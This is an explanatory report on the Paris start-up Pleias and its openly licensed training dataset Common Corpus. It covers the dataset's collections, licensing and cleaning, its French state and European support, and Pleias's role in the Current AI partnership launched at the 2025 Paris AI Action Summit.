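# Pleias, Common Corpus and public-interest AI around the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

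## What are Pleias and Common Corpus?

Pleias is a Paris start-up that trains small language models, the type of program behind chatbots, on text that anyone may legally copy and share. Common Corpus, the collection of that text, holds about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes eighteenth-century newspapers, patents, court rulings, scientific papers and computer code. Pleias coordinates the collection, with support from the French Ministry of Culture among others, and contributed it to Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that started at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

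### The company

Pierre-Carl Langlais, Anastasia Stasenko and Ivan Yamshchikov founded Pleias in 2024, according to AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025). Langlais is a digital humanities researcher and a Wikipedian. In a talk summarised in Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024), he argued that a model's abilities come directly from its training text, so choosing the text is a cultural matter as well as a legal one. Stasenko runs the company and lectures on data analysis at Sorbonne-Nouvelle University. Yamshchikov also works at a university of applied sciences in Würzburg-Schweinfurt, which probably explains why State of Open Con, a conference that included Stasenko as a speaker, calls the firm Franco-German.

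Pleias's business is document work. Mozilla Builders' *Pleias*, a profile from a programme run by the maker of the Firefox browser, places the company in "regulated industries", where clients need to know what went into a model and often cannot send their files to an outside service. Its first family of models, Pleias 1.0, has between 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters per model, the adjustable numbers inside it. GENCI's *Pleias 1.0* (2025), an article by the French public supercomputing agency, describes their main use as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the model writes an answer that cites them. Models this small run on very cheap machines. One runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, as a legal assistant for people who work with victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

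By 2026 Pleias had begun to promote data ahead of models. On its website it advertises Common Corpus alongside Synth, which generates artificial training text, and Stratum, which turns a client's scattered documents into one structured collection. It still builds specialised models, including one that picks out safety warnings in messages from passengers of RATP, the Paris transport operator.

Public-interest AI means data, tools and models built mainly for public benefit, often with public or philanthropic money. One example is Current AI, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* as a nonprofit with $400 million in commitments. Pleias is a private company that does commercial work, but Common Corpus, its main product in this report, is free to everyone, including competitors.

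### Why most training text cannot be passed on

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a very large amount of text, predicts each next token, and adjusts its parameters when it gets one wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), the Pleias team's technical paper, puts the figure for recent publicly documented models at 14 to 36 trillion.

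Token totals are only a rough measure of how much text a corpus contains. Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies with the type of text. With Pleias' tokenizer, the books and newspapers in Common Corpus average about 1.6 tokens per word, and the computer code about 3.6.

Most developers get their trillions of tokens of training text from web crawls, which copy whatever pages a program can reach. Publicly readable pages may not be free to republish, and most carry too little information to tell which licence applies, if any. Developers have argued that training on such pages is fair use under American law because the model transforms the text. That argument is much weaker for posting the text itself for others to download. Books3, a collection of books used to train many models, went offline after a takedown notice.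 Filtering a crawl for pages with a Creative Commons logo is also unreliable, because the logo on a blog may cover only a photograph and not the article around it.

Pleias therefore starts from sources whose legal status is already recorded. Text in the public domain has no copyright, either because it has expired or because it never applied. Text under an open licence still has an owner, who lets anyone reuse and redistribute it, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author. Pleias calls data open when it is accessible and falls into one of these two groups. Langlais and colleagues add that its origin and processing should be documented too.

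When Pleias has no guarantee from an established library or archive that a work is in the public domain, it applies its own date rules. For authors outside the United States, it counts 70 years from the author's death. If it cannot identify the author, it uses a cut-off of 1884, which allows for a writer who lived 70 years after publication and for the 70 years of protection after that. For American authors, it counts 95 years from publication. The German newspapers among its sources run to 1957 and the American ones to 1963, so the claim that the later issues are in the public domain must rest largely on the institutions that supplied them.

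### The releases

Pleias released the first version of Common Corpus on 20 March 2024. Its *Releasing Common Corpus* announced 500 billion words, mostly from libraries and other cultural heritage collections: 180 billion in English, 110 billion in French, 30 billion in German, and the rest in Spanish, Dutch, Italian and smaller languages. The English part included 21 million digitised American newspapers, though the programmer Simon Willison, in his own *Releasing Common Corpus*, wondered whether this figure referred to newspaper articles. Pleias described the release as a first instalment and attributed part of the delay to slow copyright checks.

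On 13 November 2024, Pleias released a much broader collection, which it counts as version one. Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) gives its size as 2,003,039,184,047 tokens, with government documents, scientific papers, code and web text added to the heritage material.

A revised version was online during the Paris summit. A blog post of 11 February 2025, jmason.ie's *PleIAs/common_corpus* (2025), quotes the dataset's page with a new total of 1,998,647,168,282 tokens. The total fell by about 4 billion tokens, but the contents changed considerably. Pleias added one collection and enlarged two others, while the remaining three shrank.

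| Collection | November 2024 (billion tokens) | February 2025 (billion tokens) | One of its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 926.5 | 886.0 | Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's newspaper archive |
| Open Government | 388.0 | 407.1 | US Patent and Trademark Office |
| Open Code | 334.7 | 283.2 | The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub |
| Open Science | 221.8 | 281.2 | OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific documents |
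| Open Web | 132.1 | 73.2 | Transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos |
| Open Semantic | none | 68.0 | Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts |

Pleias released version 2.5 of Common Corpus in early 2026 for the India AI Impact Summit. It has 2,267,302,720,836 tokens, about 13% more than the version online during the Paris summit. According to Walled Culture's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026), the new material comes from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, India, Africa and South-East Asia. The 2025 version had little material from these areas, with less than half a billion tokens of Hindi and about 0.7 billion of Korean, compared with 969 billion of English. It is hard to tell how far the balance has shifted, since Walled Culture reports 33 languages with more than a billion tokens, the same figure that Pleias gave a year earlier.

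### Inside the six collections

Totals in the rest of this section are from the 2025 version. Open Culture is the largest collection and has the oldest content. It draws on national libraries and includes nearly three million newspaper and periodical editions from Gallica, the digital library of the French National Library. Because of Open Culture, more than half of Common Corpus predates the twenty-first century.

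American patent office documents make up about half of Open Government. The rest includes European Union law, American court cases, and company filings with French and American stock market regulators. For Open Science, Pleias searched OpenAlex for documents with one of three licence types and fetched the originals, usually as PDFs. Nearly 85% of the collection's documents are in English.

Pleias made Open Code by removing low-quality files and files with restrictive licences from The Stack. Open Web consists of text from Wikipedia, Wikisource (a library of source texts), Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) and the transcripts of about two million YouTube videos. It does not use general web crawls.

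Open Semantic needed the most conversion. Its source, Wikidata, stores facts as coded triples, which a language model can hardly learn from. Pleias and Wikimedia Deutschland therefore turned the triples into sequences of words in about 300 languages, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

Each document now comes with a record of where it came from. The November 2024 edition of the dataset's page, Pleias' *Common Corpus*, lists an identifier, a file name and some technical fields, but has no licence field. The fields in the 2025 edition include licence, date, title, language and the institution that published or collected the text, and for many documents the identifier is a link to the original. Developers can therefore filter for only public-domain works or only text from before 1900.

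Public-domain text accounts for 1,139 billion tokens, or 57% of the whole. The next largest groups are text under the Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires only credit, at 288 billion, and text under the MIT licence, common for software, at 143 billion. Pleias describes every document as traceable, but Langlais and colleagues claim licence and source information only for "the vast majority". Their figures support the more cautious claim. The ten most common licences leave about 248 billion tokens unaccounted for. Since the tenth covers under 2 billion, it would take more than 130 further licence labels to cover the rest, and some of that text may well have no label.

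### From newspaper page to training text

Libraries photograph old pages, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the pictures into text. Pleias interprets the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive to mean that scanning an old work creates no new rights in it. But the process introduces errors that Pleias has to deal with. On a page of the *Mercure Français* from 25 January 1793, for example, the software turned what must have been "le duc-régent" in a report from Stockholm into "k Uc-régeik".

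Pleias first measures the damage with OCRoscope, a program that runs a language detector on the whole text and then on every run of seven words. The detector identified the *Mercure* text as French with more than 99% confidence, but it failed to recognise 41% of the short runs, which gave a quality score of 59%. The French National Library's estimate for the whole document was 85%. The library counts valid words, whereas in OCRoscope one garbled word can spoil seven overlapping runs. Still, a developer who relied on the library's figure would expect a much cleaner text. When more precision is worth the computing time, Pleias has a slower model that marks individual errors, such as "irom" for "from".

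Pleias corrects errors in the scanned text with OCRonos, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that it trained to fix wrong letters and words that are broken or run together. OCRonos mostly leaves correct words alone. But Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged text, so a corrected passage may be partly a guess at what an eighteenth-century journalist wrote. That is tolerable for teaching a model French but much less so for a historian, who would want the link back to the scan. Some errors remain in the corpus, and the team suggests that they might help models cope with typing mistakes.

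Old newspapers also contain language that few developers want a model to repeat. Pleias trained a small classifier, Celadon, to give text separate scores from 0 to 3 for violence and for hostility over race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The team used Llama 3.1, another Meta model, to label the training data after tuning its instructions against a small set of human judgements. Celadon scores 100,000 samples in five minutes, while the Llama model takes 3.4 hours. Pleias removes passages with high scores or has a model rewrite them, as Stasenko explains in *Announcing Common Corpus*.

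The last step is removing personal data, which matters mainly for modern administrative and web text. Pleias uses Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to find phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses and web links. It replaces them with invented but realistic values, so that a model still learns what a phone number looks like. With its standard settings, Presidio caught 55 to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, and Pleias' own search patterns raised that to 85%. Pleias also removed some French administrative pages entirely because their details could identify a person indirectly. It has not released the model it used to filter out these pages, although in November 2024 it had described all its curation tools as open source.

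## What did the French state contribute to Common Corpus?

The French state supported Common Corpus through LANGU:IA, a small team inside the administration, and through computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Pleias also presents the dataset as groundwork for ALT-EDIC, a European body for language technology that France leads. The evidence is strongest for the computing time, because GENCI, the agency that allocates it, has published its own account of the project. The evidence about LANGU:IA and ALT-EDIC comes almost entirely from Pleias' acknowledgements. There is no published sum, contract or grant for the dataset.

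### LANGU:IA

LANGU:IA is a "state start-up", a government team rather than a company. According to beta.gouv.fr's *About us*, a page from the DINUM unit that runs the scheme, a civil servant leads a team of two to four people, who have six months to prove that a digital product works. The team has no capital and is not a legal entity, so any contract with Pleias would have to come from the ministry, DINUM or another public body. DINUM counted more than 248 active state start-ups in its review of 2024.

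The name LANGU:IA also refers to a larger plan, set out in the Ministère de la Culture's *Rapport au Parlement sur la langue française* (2025), for a French-language AI centre at Villers-Cotterêts, north-east of Paris. In 2024 the ministry's language office and France 2030, the state's investment plan, paid for three studies on how to create the centre. The ministry and DINUM had started the state start-up that January to try out the centre's work in advance.

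The start-up's best-known product is compar:IA, a free website that opened in October 2024. A user puts a question to two unnamed chatbots, picks the better answer and then learns which models they were. The team publishes these preferences as open data, which developers can use to improve their models in French. The start-up is now more or less identified with compar:IA. On its Hugging Face page, the Ministère de la Culture gives the "languia" start-up's address for information about compar:IA. The ministry does not mention Common Corpus in the pages on LANGU:IA in its report to Parliament.

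Common Corpus does fit what the government wanted, though. Before Pleias existed under that name, the digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot backed a trial of a French-language data hub, also called Villers-Cotterêts, to increase the presence of French in AI models, according to a press release on transformation.gouv.fr. The Ministère de la Culture later said that one of LANGU:IA's two tasks was to supply French-language content to large language models. An open dataset with a large share of French text serves that aim more directly than a chatbot comparison site does.

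Pleias has credited the state in every major release, but not always in the same way. The table compares the credits in Pleias' first announcement, its November 2024 announcement, the version 2.5 page as Walled Culture quotes it, and the April 2026 version of the technical paper by Langlais and colleagues.

| Credited | March 2024 | November 2024 | Version 2.5, early 2026 | Paper, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
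| Ministry of Culture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LANGU:IA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DINUM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ALT-EDIC | No | Yes, its "prefiguration" | Yes, its "prefiguration" | Yes, its "prefiguration" |
| Jean Zay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing companies | None | Nvidia, Nebius AI, Tracto AI | Tracto AI | Scaleway, Tracto AI |

Only the Ministry of Culture appears in all four sets of credits. ALT-EDIC and Jean Zay were added between March and November 2024, when the corpus grew beyond heritage texts. LANGU:IA and DINUM are missing from the version 2.5 credits but reappear in the paper a few months later, so the omission looks more like shortened wording than a change in the relationship.

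The latest and strongest claim about LANGU:IA is in the 2026 paper, where Langlais and colleagues write that its support "made possible" the creation of the Open Culture datasets, which hold about 44% of all tokens in the corpus. They do not explain what the support was. It could plausibly have been staff time, introductions to institutions or money for the collecting work. It is very unlikely to have been the texts themselves, since much of Open Culture comes from bulk files that libraries had already put online, and one of the largest extractions, about two million books, came from the Internet Archive, an American non-profit. The LANGU:IA team also had little time to contribute to the first release, which Pleias published less than three months after LANGU:IA began.

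### ALT-EDIC

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a legal body that the European Commission introduced in 2023 so that member states could run digital infrastructure together. The Commission created the one for language data and AI, the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), by a decision of 7 February 2024. ALT-EDIC can act as a legal entity in every member state, and its main tasks are to pool language data and to organise tests in which developers run their systems on the same unseen material.

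Twelve countries belonged when the members first met on 8 March 2024. The Ministère de la Culture (2024) lists them as Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia and Spain. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Malta, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia were observers. A year later there were eighteen members and seven observers. The figure of 25 member states sometimes used in French documents includes the observers.

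At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the culture and economy ministries announced a launch event for the alliance (Ministère de la Culture, 2025). The inauguration took place on 20 March at the château of Villers-Cotterêts, which houses ALT-EDIC's seat and a state centre for the French language.

On that day 38 firms, 20 of them French, joined ALT-EDIC's industrial consortium with a letter of commitment. The Ministère de la Culture lists Pleias among them, alongside Airbus Defence and Space, Orange and the French AI laboratory Kyutai. The consortium gives companies a part in ALT-EDIC's governance and a say in its priorities. Pleias is also one of 15 French partners listed for the projects that ALT-EDIC runs with EU money, but the ministry does not specify which projects Pleias works on or how much it receives. Both lists date from a year after the first release of Common Corpus, so they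 do not show that ALT-EDIC paid for the dataset.

Pleias makes a more limited claim about the dataset itself. Since November 2024, it has said that LANGU:IA supported Common Corpus as part of the "prefiguration of the service offering" of ALT-EDIC. In French administration, prefiguration is the stage at which a team designs and tries out an institution's work before the institution is fully running. Common Corpus would then be an early example of the pooled data that ALT-EDIC might offer. That does not make it an ALT-EDIC product or mean that the other member states chose or funded it.

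The dates support this reading. ALT-EDIC was six weeks old when Pleias released the first version, and its director, Edouard Geoffrois, took office only in January 2025, after the November release. The ministry also describes LANGU:IA slightly differently from Pleias. In its report to Parliament, it presents the start-up as preparation for LANGU:IA's own centre, which is the French branch of ALT-EDIC. Common Corpus is therefore connected to the European body through a French project that was still in preparation. Langlais and Stasenko's slides, *Data Commons*, nevertheless call Common Corpus "an EU initiative", although the only public supporter they name is the French ministry.

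By its inauguration, ALT-EDIC's own results were mostly organisational. It had won four calls under the EU's Digital Europe programme, worth €88 million to ALT-EDIC and more than sixty partners. One project has €4 million to build the technical infrastructure. Another, LLMs4EU, has €40 million to develop methods for collecting data and evaluating models, and to build models for energy, telecoms, tourism, public services and science. Of the other two, OpenEuroLLM aims to build open multilingual models, and LLM-BRIDGE is meant to help start-ups and other firms use such models. At the inauguration, the ministers announced no finished dataset or model, but they did announce talks with AI Factory France, a computing programme, about coordinating data collection and access to machines.

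It is unclear whether ALT-EDIC has since used Common Corpus in any of its services. In April 2026, two years after the first release, Pleias was still writing of a "prefiguration". The ministry's language office has continued to support Pleias directly. On 20 March 2026, OPERAS's *Discoverability of francophone scientific content* (2026) announced FrenchScienceCommons, a set of 1.25 million French-language theses and articles. The office's support enabled Pleias to build it with a Quebec research chair and OPERAS, a European organisation for open research publishing.

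### Computing time on Jean Zay

Pleias stored and processed part of the corpus on Jean Zay and also trained the Pleias 1.0 models there. The published figures cover only the training.

GENCI dates the allocation of machine time to 2024 and lists it under its Grand Challenge programme, which usually gives a few selected teams early use of new equipment. The team consisted of Pleias' three founders, and GENCI lists their university affiliations alongside the company. The project therefore had ties to academic research, but a private firm led it and used the resulting models in its business.

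The smaller model, with 350 million parameters, took 2,944 chip-hours to train on H100s, Nvidia's chips for AI training. The larger one, with 1.2 billion, took 23,040, equivalent to running 192 chips for five days. It needed about eight times as much computing time because it is bigger and was trained on more text, first on all of Common Corpus once and then on a filtered part of it three more times. Langlais and colleagues do not name the machine next to these figures, but GENCI confirms that the models were trained on Jean Zay.

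GENCI puts the carbon footprint of the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 4 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and says this is several dozen times less than current industry standards. It does not say how it calculated the figure or which models it used for comparison, and a model this small would have a lower footprint than almost any large one.

The 4 tonnes also seem high for a single run on French electricity. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 23,040 hours come to roughly 16 megawatt-hours. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government's AI plan from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, puts emissions from French power at 21.3 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and the EU average at 292 grams in 2023. The chips would account for about a third of a tonne at the French rate and 4.7 tonnes at the European one. Cooling and the rest of the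 servers add to this, but not enough to multiply the French figure by twelve. GENCI may have used an average for a wider region, or included test runs and the manufacture of the hardware. If it used a European average, the run's true footprint was well below the published figure.

### What the support may have been worth

For scale, DINUM's FAST fund for state start-ups put more than €10 million into nearly 80 of them in the almost five years to spring 2024 (DINUM, 2024), an average of about €125,000 each. It is unclear whether LANGU:IA received any of this money, and even if it did, Common Corpus was only part of the team's work.

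The two training runs used 25,984 chip-hours of computing time, which would have cost about €78,000 at an assumed commercial price of €3 an hour. This estimate leaves out the help of Jean Zay's engineers and the storage and processing of the corpus, for which neither Pleias nor GENCI gives any hours. The €88 million for ALT-EDIC's projects does not belong in the total, since that money is for other work and many other partners.

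### Why a culture ministry was interested

The Ministry of Culture is responsible for French language policy and regards AI as a threat to the position of French. After the October 2024 Francophonie summit, a meeting of French-speaking states, the ministry complained that AI systems work on data that is 90% English and only 0.2% French. It gives no source for these numbers, but they are close to what Langlais and Stasenko report for Meta's Llama models, whose training text was as much as 90% English, with 8% code and about 2% all other languages combined.

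French makes up a much larger share of Common Corpus. Pleias' November 2024 release had 266 billion French tokens, or about 13% of the total. The absolute amount is also much larger. If French made up 0.2% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Langlais and Stasenko give for Llama 3, the set would contain only 30 billion French tokens.

The ministry also oversees institutions that have spent decades digitising old books, newspapers and broadcasts. Gilles Pécout, president of the French National Library, writes in the Ministère de la Culture's report to Parliament that the library wants to use its collections to train AI in French, and names ALT-EDIC and LANGU:IA as ways to do so. France's national AI coordinator said in ActuIA in December 2024 that the state was paying to prepare such archives for training, within data protection and copyright law.

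This policy benefited Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, as well as Pleias. Through France 2030, the state also supports ARGIMI, a project in which Mistral works with the National Library and the national broadcasting archive. Like Common Corpus, ARGIMI uses heritage material that is free of rights. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle describes ARGIMI's purpose as improving Mistral's own models, whereas Common Corpus is open to any developer.

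The ministry wants more French in AI models, but it also has to protect the copyright of the writers, publishers and newspapers that own most modern French text. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, promised at the inauguration of ALT-EDIC that all data it used would be subject to contracts and payment, according to the speech published by the Ministère de la Culture. She probably meant only works whose owners could claim a fee, although taken literally her promise would also rule out freely reusable datasets such as Common Corpus.

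The ministry could therefore support Common Corpus without taking sides between AI companies and rights holders. But the same choice of texts limits how well the dataset can serve the ministry's aim of teaching models French references and ways of thinking. Few recent novels or newspapers are free to copy, so Common Corpus contains plenty of nineteenth-century French but very little contemporary literature. ALT-EDIC would need to add more contemporary work through the paid contracts that Dati promised.

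## What part did Pleias play at the Paris summit and in Current AI?

Pleias had a small role at the Paris summit. Current AI, which launched there on 11 February 2025, listed the company as one of five "supporters" and Stasenko as one of eleven "champions". Pleias contributed Common Corpus to the partnership in kind. There is no public sign of a grant from Current AI to Pleias, and the projects it had announced by July 2026 are at most indirectly linked to the dataset.

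### The summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, which brought participants from more than 100 countries to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul had focused on AI safety. The Paris agenda also covered jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. Fifty-eight states, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the closing declaration, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China and India were among the signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign, which drew strong criticism, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

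In the declaration, the signatories announced that "founding members" had launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to connect scattered public and private projects and support them with data, computing power, auditing, training and finance. They did not name the founding members, give a budget or mention Current AI. Current AI is probably the main vehicle for the platform, since it launched on the second day of the summit with much the same aims.

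### Current AI at its launch

Current AI started with $400 million, according to its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The release divides Current AI's backers into four groups.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Core partners | The French government; Google and Salesforce; the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations; AI Collaborative |
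| Country partners | France, Germany, Switzerland, Finland and Slovenia in Europe; Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco in Africa; Chile in South America |
| Supporters | Pleias, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation |
| Champions | Eleven individuals, among them Anastasia Stasenko of Pleias, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn |

Computer Weekly also writes of nine governments but names ten, adding India, which is not on Current AI's list. The release does not break the $400 million down by backer. The Next Web's July 2026 article *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts the French government's share at €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. It is unclear how much, if anything, the other eight countries paid.

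The $2.5 billion figure is a fundraising goal for the first five years. Current AI left it out of the launch release, but the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* confirms it. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, calls the first $400 million an endowment, which suggests the money has already been received. The Next Web calls it "commitments", which backers may pay over several years.

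Martin Tisné founded Current AI. At the time, he ran the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, and was France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He therefore had a formal role with both of the backers that Current AI names first in its release.

Current AI planned to work on data, openness and accountability. The data work meant widening access to valuable local datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Openness covered shared standards and tools that anyone can adapt, and accountability covered transparency, auditing and public involvement. Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data he had in mind is not on the internet. Governments hold it or could create it, and would have to release it in ways that protect privacy. He also wanted to fund small models for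 specific uses because they need less energy and are easier to deploy safely.

Pleias's small specialised models and open dataset fit part of this plan very well. But Common Corpus gathers text that was mostly public already, so it does little to open up the medical or administrative records Tisné described, which are harder to obtain and riskier to share.

### Supporter, champion and donor

The champions signed an open letter in support of Current AI. The Star's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025) reported that the partnership announced their backing on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. Besides Stasenko, the champions included the heads of Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Kyutai, three better-known European AI developers. Current AI thanked the group for its "expertise and insight" and did not mention any payment from them.

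The five supporters joined as organisations, and each had a leader among the champions. Mistral did not become a supporter, even though Mensch signed the letter. Pleias therefore went further than France's best-known AI company, but it got little attention for doing so. Kahn's article names Hugging Face, Instacart and Sakana AI and includes Pleias only among the "others".

Current AI does not define "supporter". Kahn takes the label to mean a smaller financial commitment than a core partner's. That may be right for Instacart, a large grocery delivery company, but Pleias's only documented contribution is the dataset, Common Corpus. Pleias wrote on the dataset's page that it had created Common Corpus with several partners and "contributed in-kind to Current AI initiative", according to a copy of the description posted on jmason.ie on 11 February.

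Current AI's launch release does not mention Common Corpus, so the evidence for the donation comes from Pleias. The claim is easy to believe, since Pleias gave up very little. Common Corpus had been free to download since 2024, and a donation could not give Current AI any right to the text that other users lacked. Most likely Pleias let the new partnership present the dataset as one of its first resources, perhaps with an offer of further work. Pleias put no money value on the donation on the dataset's page, and it is unclear whether the $400 million includes any gifts in kind.

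In the April 2026 version of their paper, Langlais and colleagues call Common Corpus "part of the Current AI initiative". This is a stronger claim than the one from 2025, because it suggests that Current AI counts the dataset among its own projects, not just that Pleias once contributed it. Pleias may only have shortened the earlier wording. The safest description is still the one from February 2025, that Pleias supported Current AI by contributing a dataset.

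Pleias did not receive one of Current AI's first grants, which went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

### The "main deliverable" claim

In its article on Pleias 1.0, GENCI makes the bigger claim that Common Corpus was recognised in February 2025 as "one of the main deliverables" of the summit. It also quotes a description of the corpus as the largest open database for training large language models. GENCI does not say who recognised the corpus or where the quotation comes from. The claim probably came from the Pleias team, because much of the article is in the first person plural ("we demonstrated", "we generated"), and "we" refers to the people who built the models.

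Neither Pleias nor Common Corpus is among the 35 projects or "10 major deliverables" in the closest official list, which is in the French government's *France 2030* (2025). This press release of 10 February covers the "AI Convergence" challenges, for which the state selected the 35 projects in late 2024 to produce AI for the common good in time for the summit. More than 100 teams applied in four working days, a jury from several ministries chose the winners, and the prizes totalled more than €1 million. The government then picked out the 10 deliverables.

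One item on the list, "a publicly accessible database of French cultural heritage", is an image search engine from the national broadcasting archive, the computer science institute Inria and the French National Library. The description could easily be mistaken for one of Common Corpus, but Common Corpus contains only text, while the partners planned to search hundreds of millions of digitised pages for illustrations.

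The list covers a single programme, so the omission does not prove GENCI wrong. An official may have praised Common Corpus in a speech or another summary of the summit, and GENCI's quotation marks suggest that somebody used those words. But the summit declaration mentions no dataset, and Current AI mentions Pleias but not Common Corpus. Without the original wording, the claim is best read as the project's own account of its success.

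Official recognition would also have meant less than it sounds, because the French government counted unfinished projects as major deliverables. These included a brain cancer database whose project was still at the launch stage and a deepfake detector that the government marked "in progress". Common Corpus was already finished and available to download.

### Current AI since the summit

Current AI spent most of its first year setting itself up. It announced an interim committee in May and was looking for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026, according to *Open Source Is Mischief*, Graham's interview with her for MIT Solve. Bdeir had led AI strategy at Mozilla and before that founded littleBits, a maker of electronic building blocks for children. She already knew Pleias' work because she had written guidelines for open training datasets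 with Langlais and others.

Bdeir describes her strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants, builds its own products with partners, and tries to turn separate open-source projects into a movement. Her long-term aim is a public-interest "stack" that covers every layer of an AI system, from the hardware to the application.

Bdeir's interest in data is partly personal. In the interview that Graham wrote up, she told the host, Hala Hanna, that she once asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. It showed small, neat plates with hardly any food, hummus that was orange, and no water. She spent most of a day trying to find out which training images had caused this, and blames the many pictures of the Arab world that Western artists and photographers made in colonial times. At Current AI she set up a grant programme called Culture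 Preservation for work that keeps AI from flattening cultures in this way.

Current AI's first grants came to $3.2 million, less than 1% of the $400 million in commitments, although grants are only part of what it spends. They fund datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools to audit AI systems. Fundraising has been slow. In July 2026, with more than a quarter of the five years gone, commitments were still only a little above $400 million, or about 16% of the $2.5 billion goal.

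Current AI has been quicker to build things. It worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. It also agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company and another of the original supporters, to develop open technology for Japanese and for communities that large models serve poorly.

Current AI's most ambitious product so far is Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations built it from existing parts in seven weeks. It is the first stage of a twelve-month project to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open components, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Users can see which tools the chatbot uses and delete all their data with one click.

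Alpha Chat is also the part of Current AI's work most likely to involve Common Corpus. The chatbot runs on Apertus, a Swiss language model from two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. GENCI lists Apertus among at least seven European models trained on some part of Common Corpus. If that is right, Current AI's chatbot uses a model trained partly on text that Pleias collected. But GENCI says this in the same article as the "deliverable" claim, and gives no figure for how much of the text was used to train Apertus. EPFL does not mention Pleias or Common Corpus in its announcement.

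Current AI's process for choosing Apertus helps the case for datasets like Common Corpus. It had open models assessed for data traceability, openness, governance and language coverage. To do well on traceability, a developer needs training text with a documented origin, which Pleias offers.

Pleias may also have helped with Alpha Chat directly, since The Next Web names only three of the ten contributors (Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab). Common Corpus is less likely to have been much use for Suno Sutra, because the version Pleias contributed in 2025 had very little Hindi text.

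Current AI and Pleias also differ somewhat on what makes data acceptable. Pleias checks whether anyone may legally reuse a text, while Bdeir also wants the consent of the community it comes from. She complains that companies train models for Indigenous languages on missionaries' Bible translations before the speakers have had a say. Many old translations are out of copyright, so they would pass a purely legal check. The Amazon project keeps its data in the territory, unlike Common Corpus, which anyone can download.

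### Corporate funders, safety and scale

Current AI presents itself as an alternative to the big technology companies, but its two corporate core partners are Google and Salesforce, both American. Bdeir told Hanna that she objects to "a handful of companies" deciding how people experience AI, and Google is one of the largest of them. She also said that governments now pay for open AI mainly because they worry about depending on American technology firms.

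She replies that the backers expect no return. The Next Web quotes her as saying, "They're not investors, they're funders." Five of the seven core partners are foundations, philanthropic groups or the French state, and no funder can take back software or data once Current AI has released it under an open licence. These points address the worry about profit better than the worry about influence. A company that earns nothing from a fund can still shape its agenda, because the people running it hope for another donation. Outsiders can't judge that risk from the launch release, which doesn't state how much each partner gives or who approves the grants. The first grants are mildly reassuring, since they include tools for holding AI systems to account.

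The Paris summit gave AI safety less attention than earlier summits had. In the declaration, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but promised little more than to keep working on transparency and on risks to reliable information. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, saw the change as progress. She told Computer Weekly that the Bletchley summit had framed open-source AI as a risk, and that people in Paris increasingly recognized openness as "essential" to safety.

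The two sides disagree about whether open release helps people who look for faults more than it helps people who want to do harm. The question is serious for powerful models, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. It matters much less for Common Corpus, because nearly all of the text was public before Pleias collected it.

Size is the more practical problem. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, welcomed Current AI in 2025 partly because it already had a budget. He said the field had plenty of ethics committees and think tanks but had never had a global public institution creating public AI resources. More than a year later, Bdeir had to defend grants of $3.2 million. "Scale is not always the measure," she said. "That is the Big Tech paradigm."

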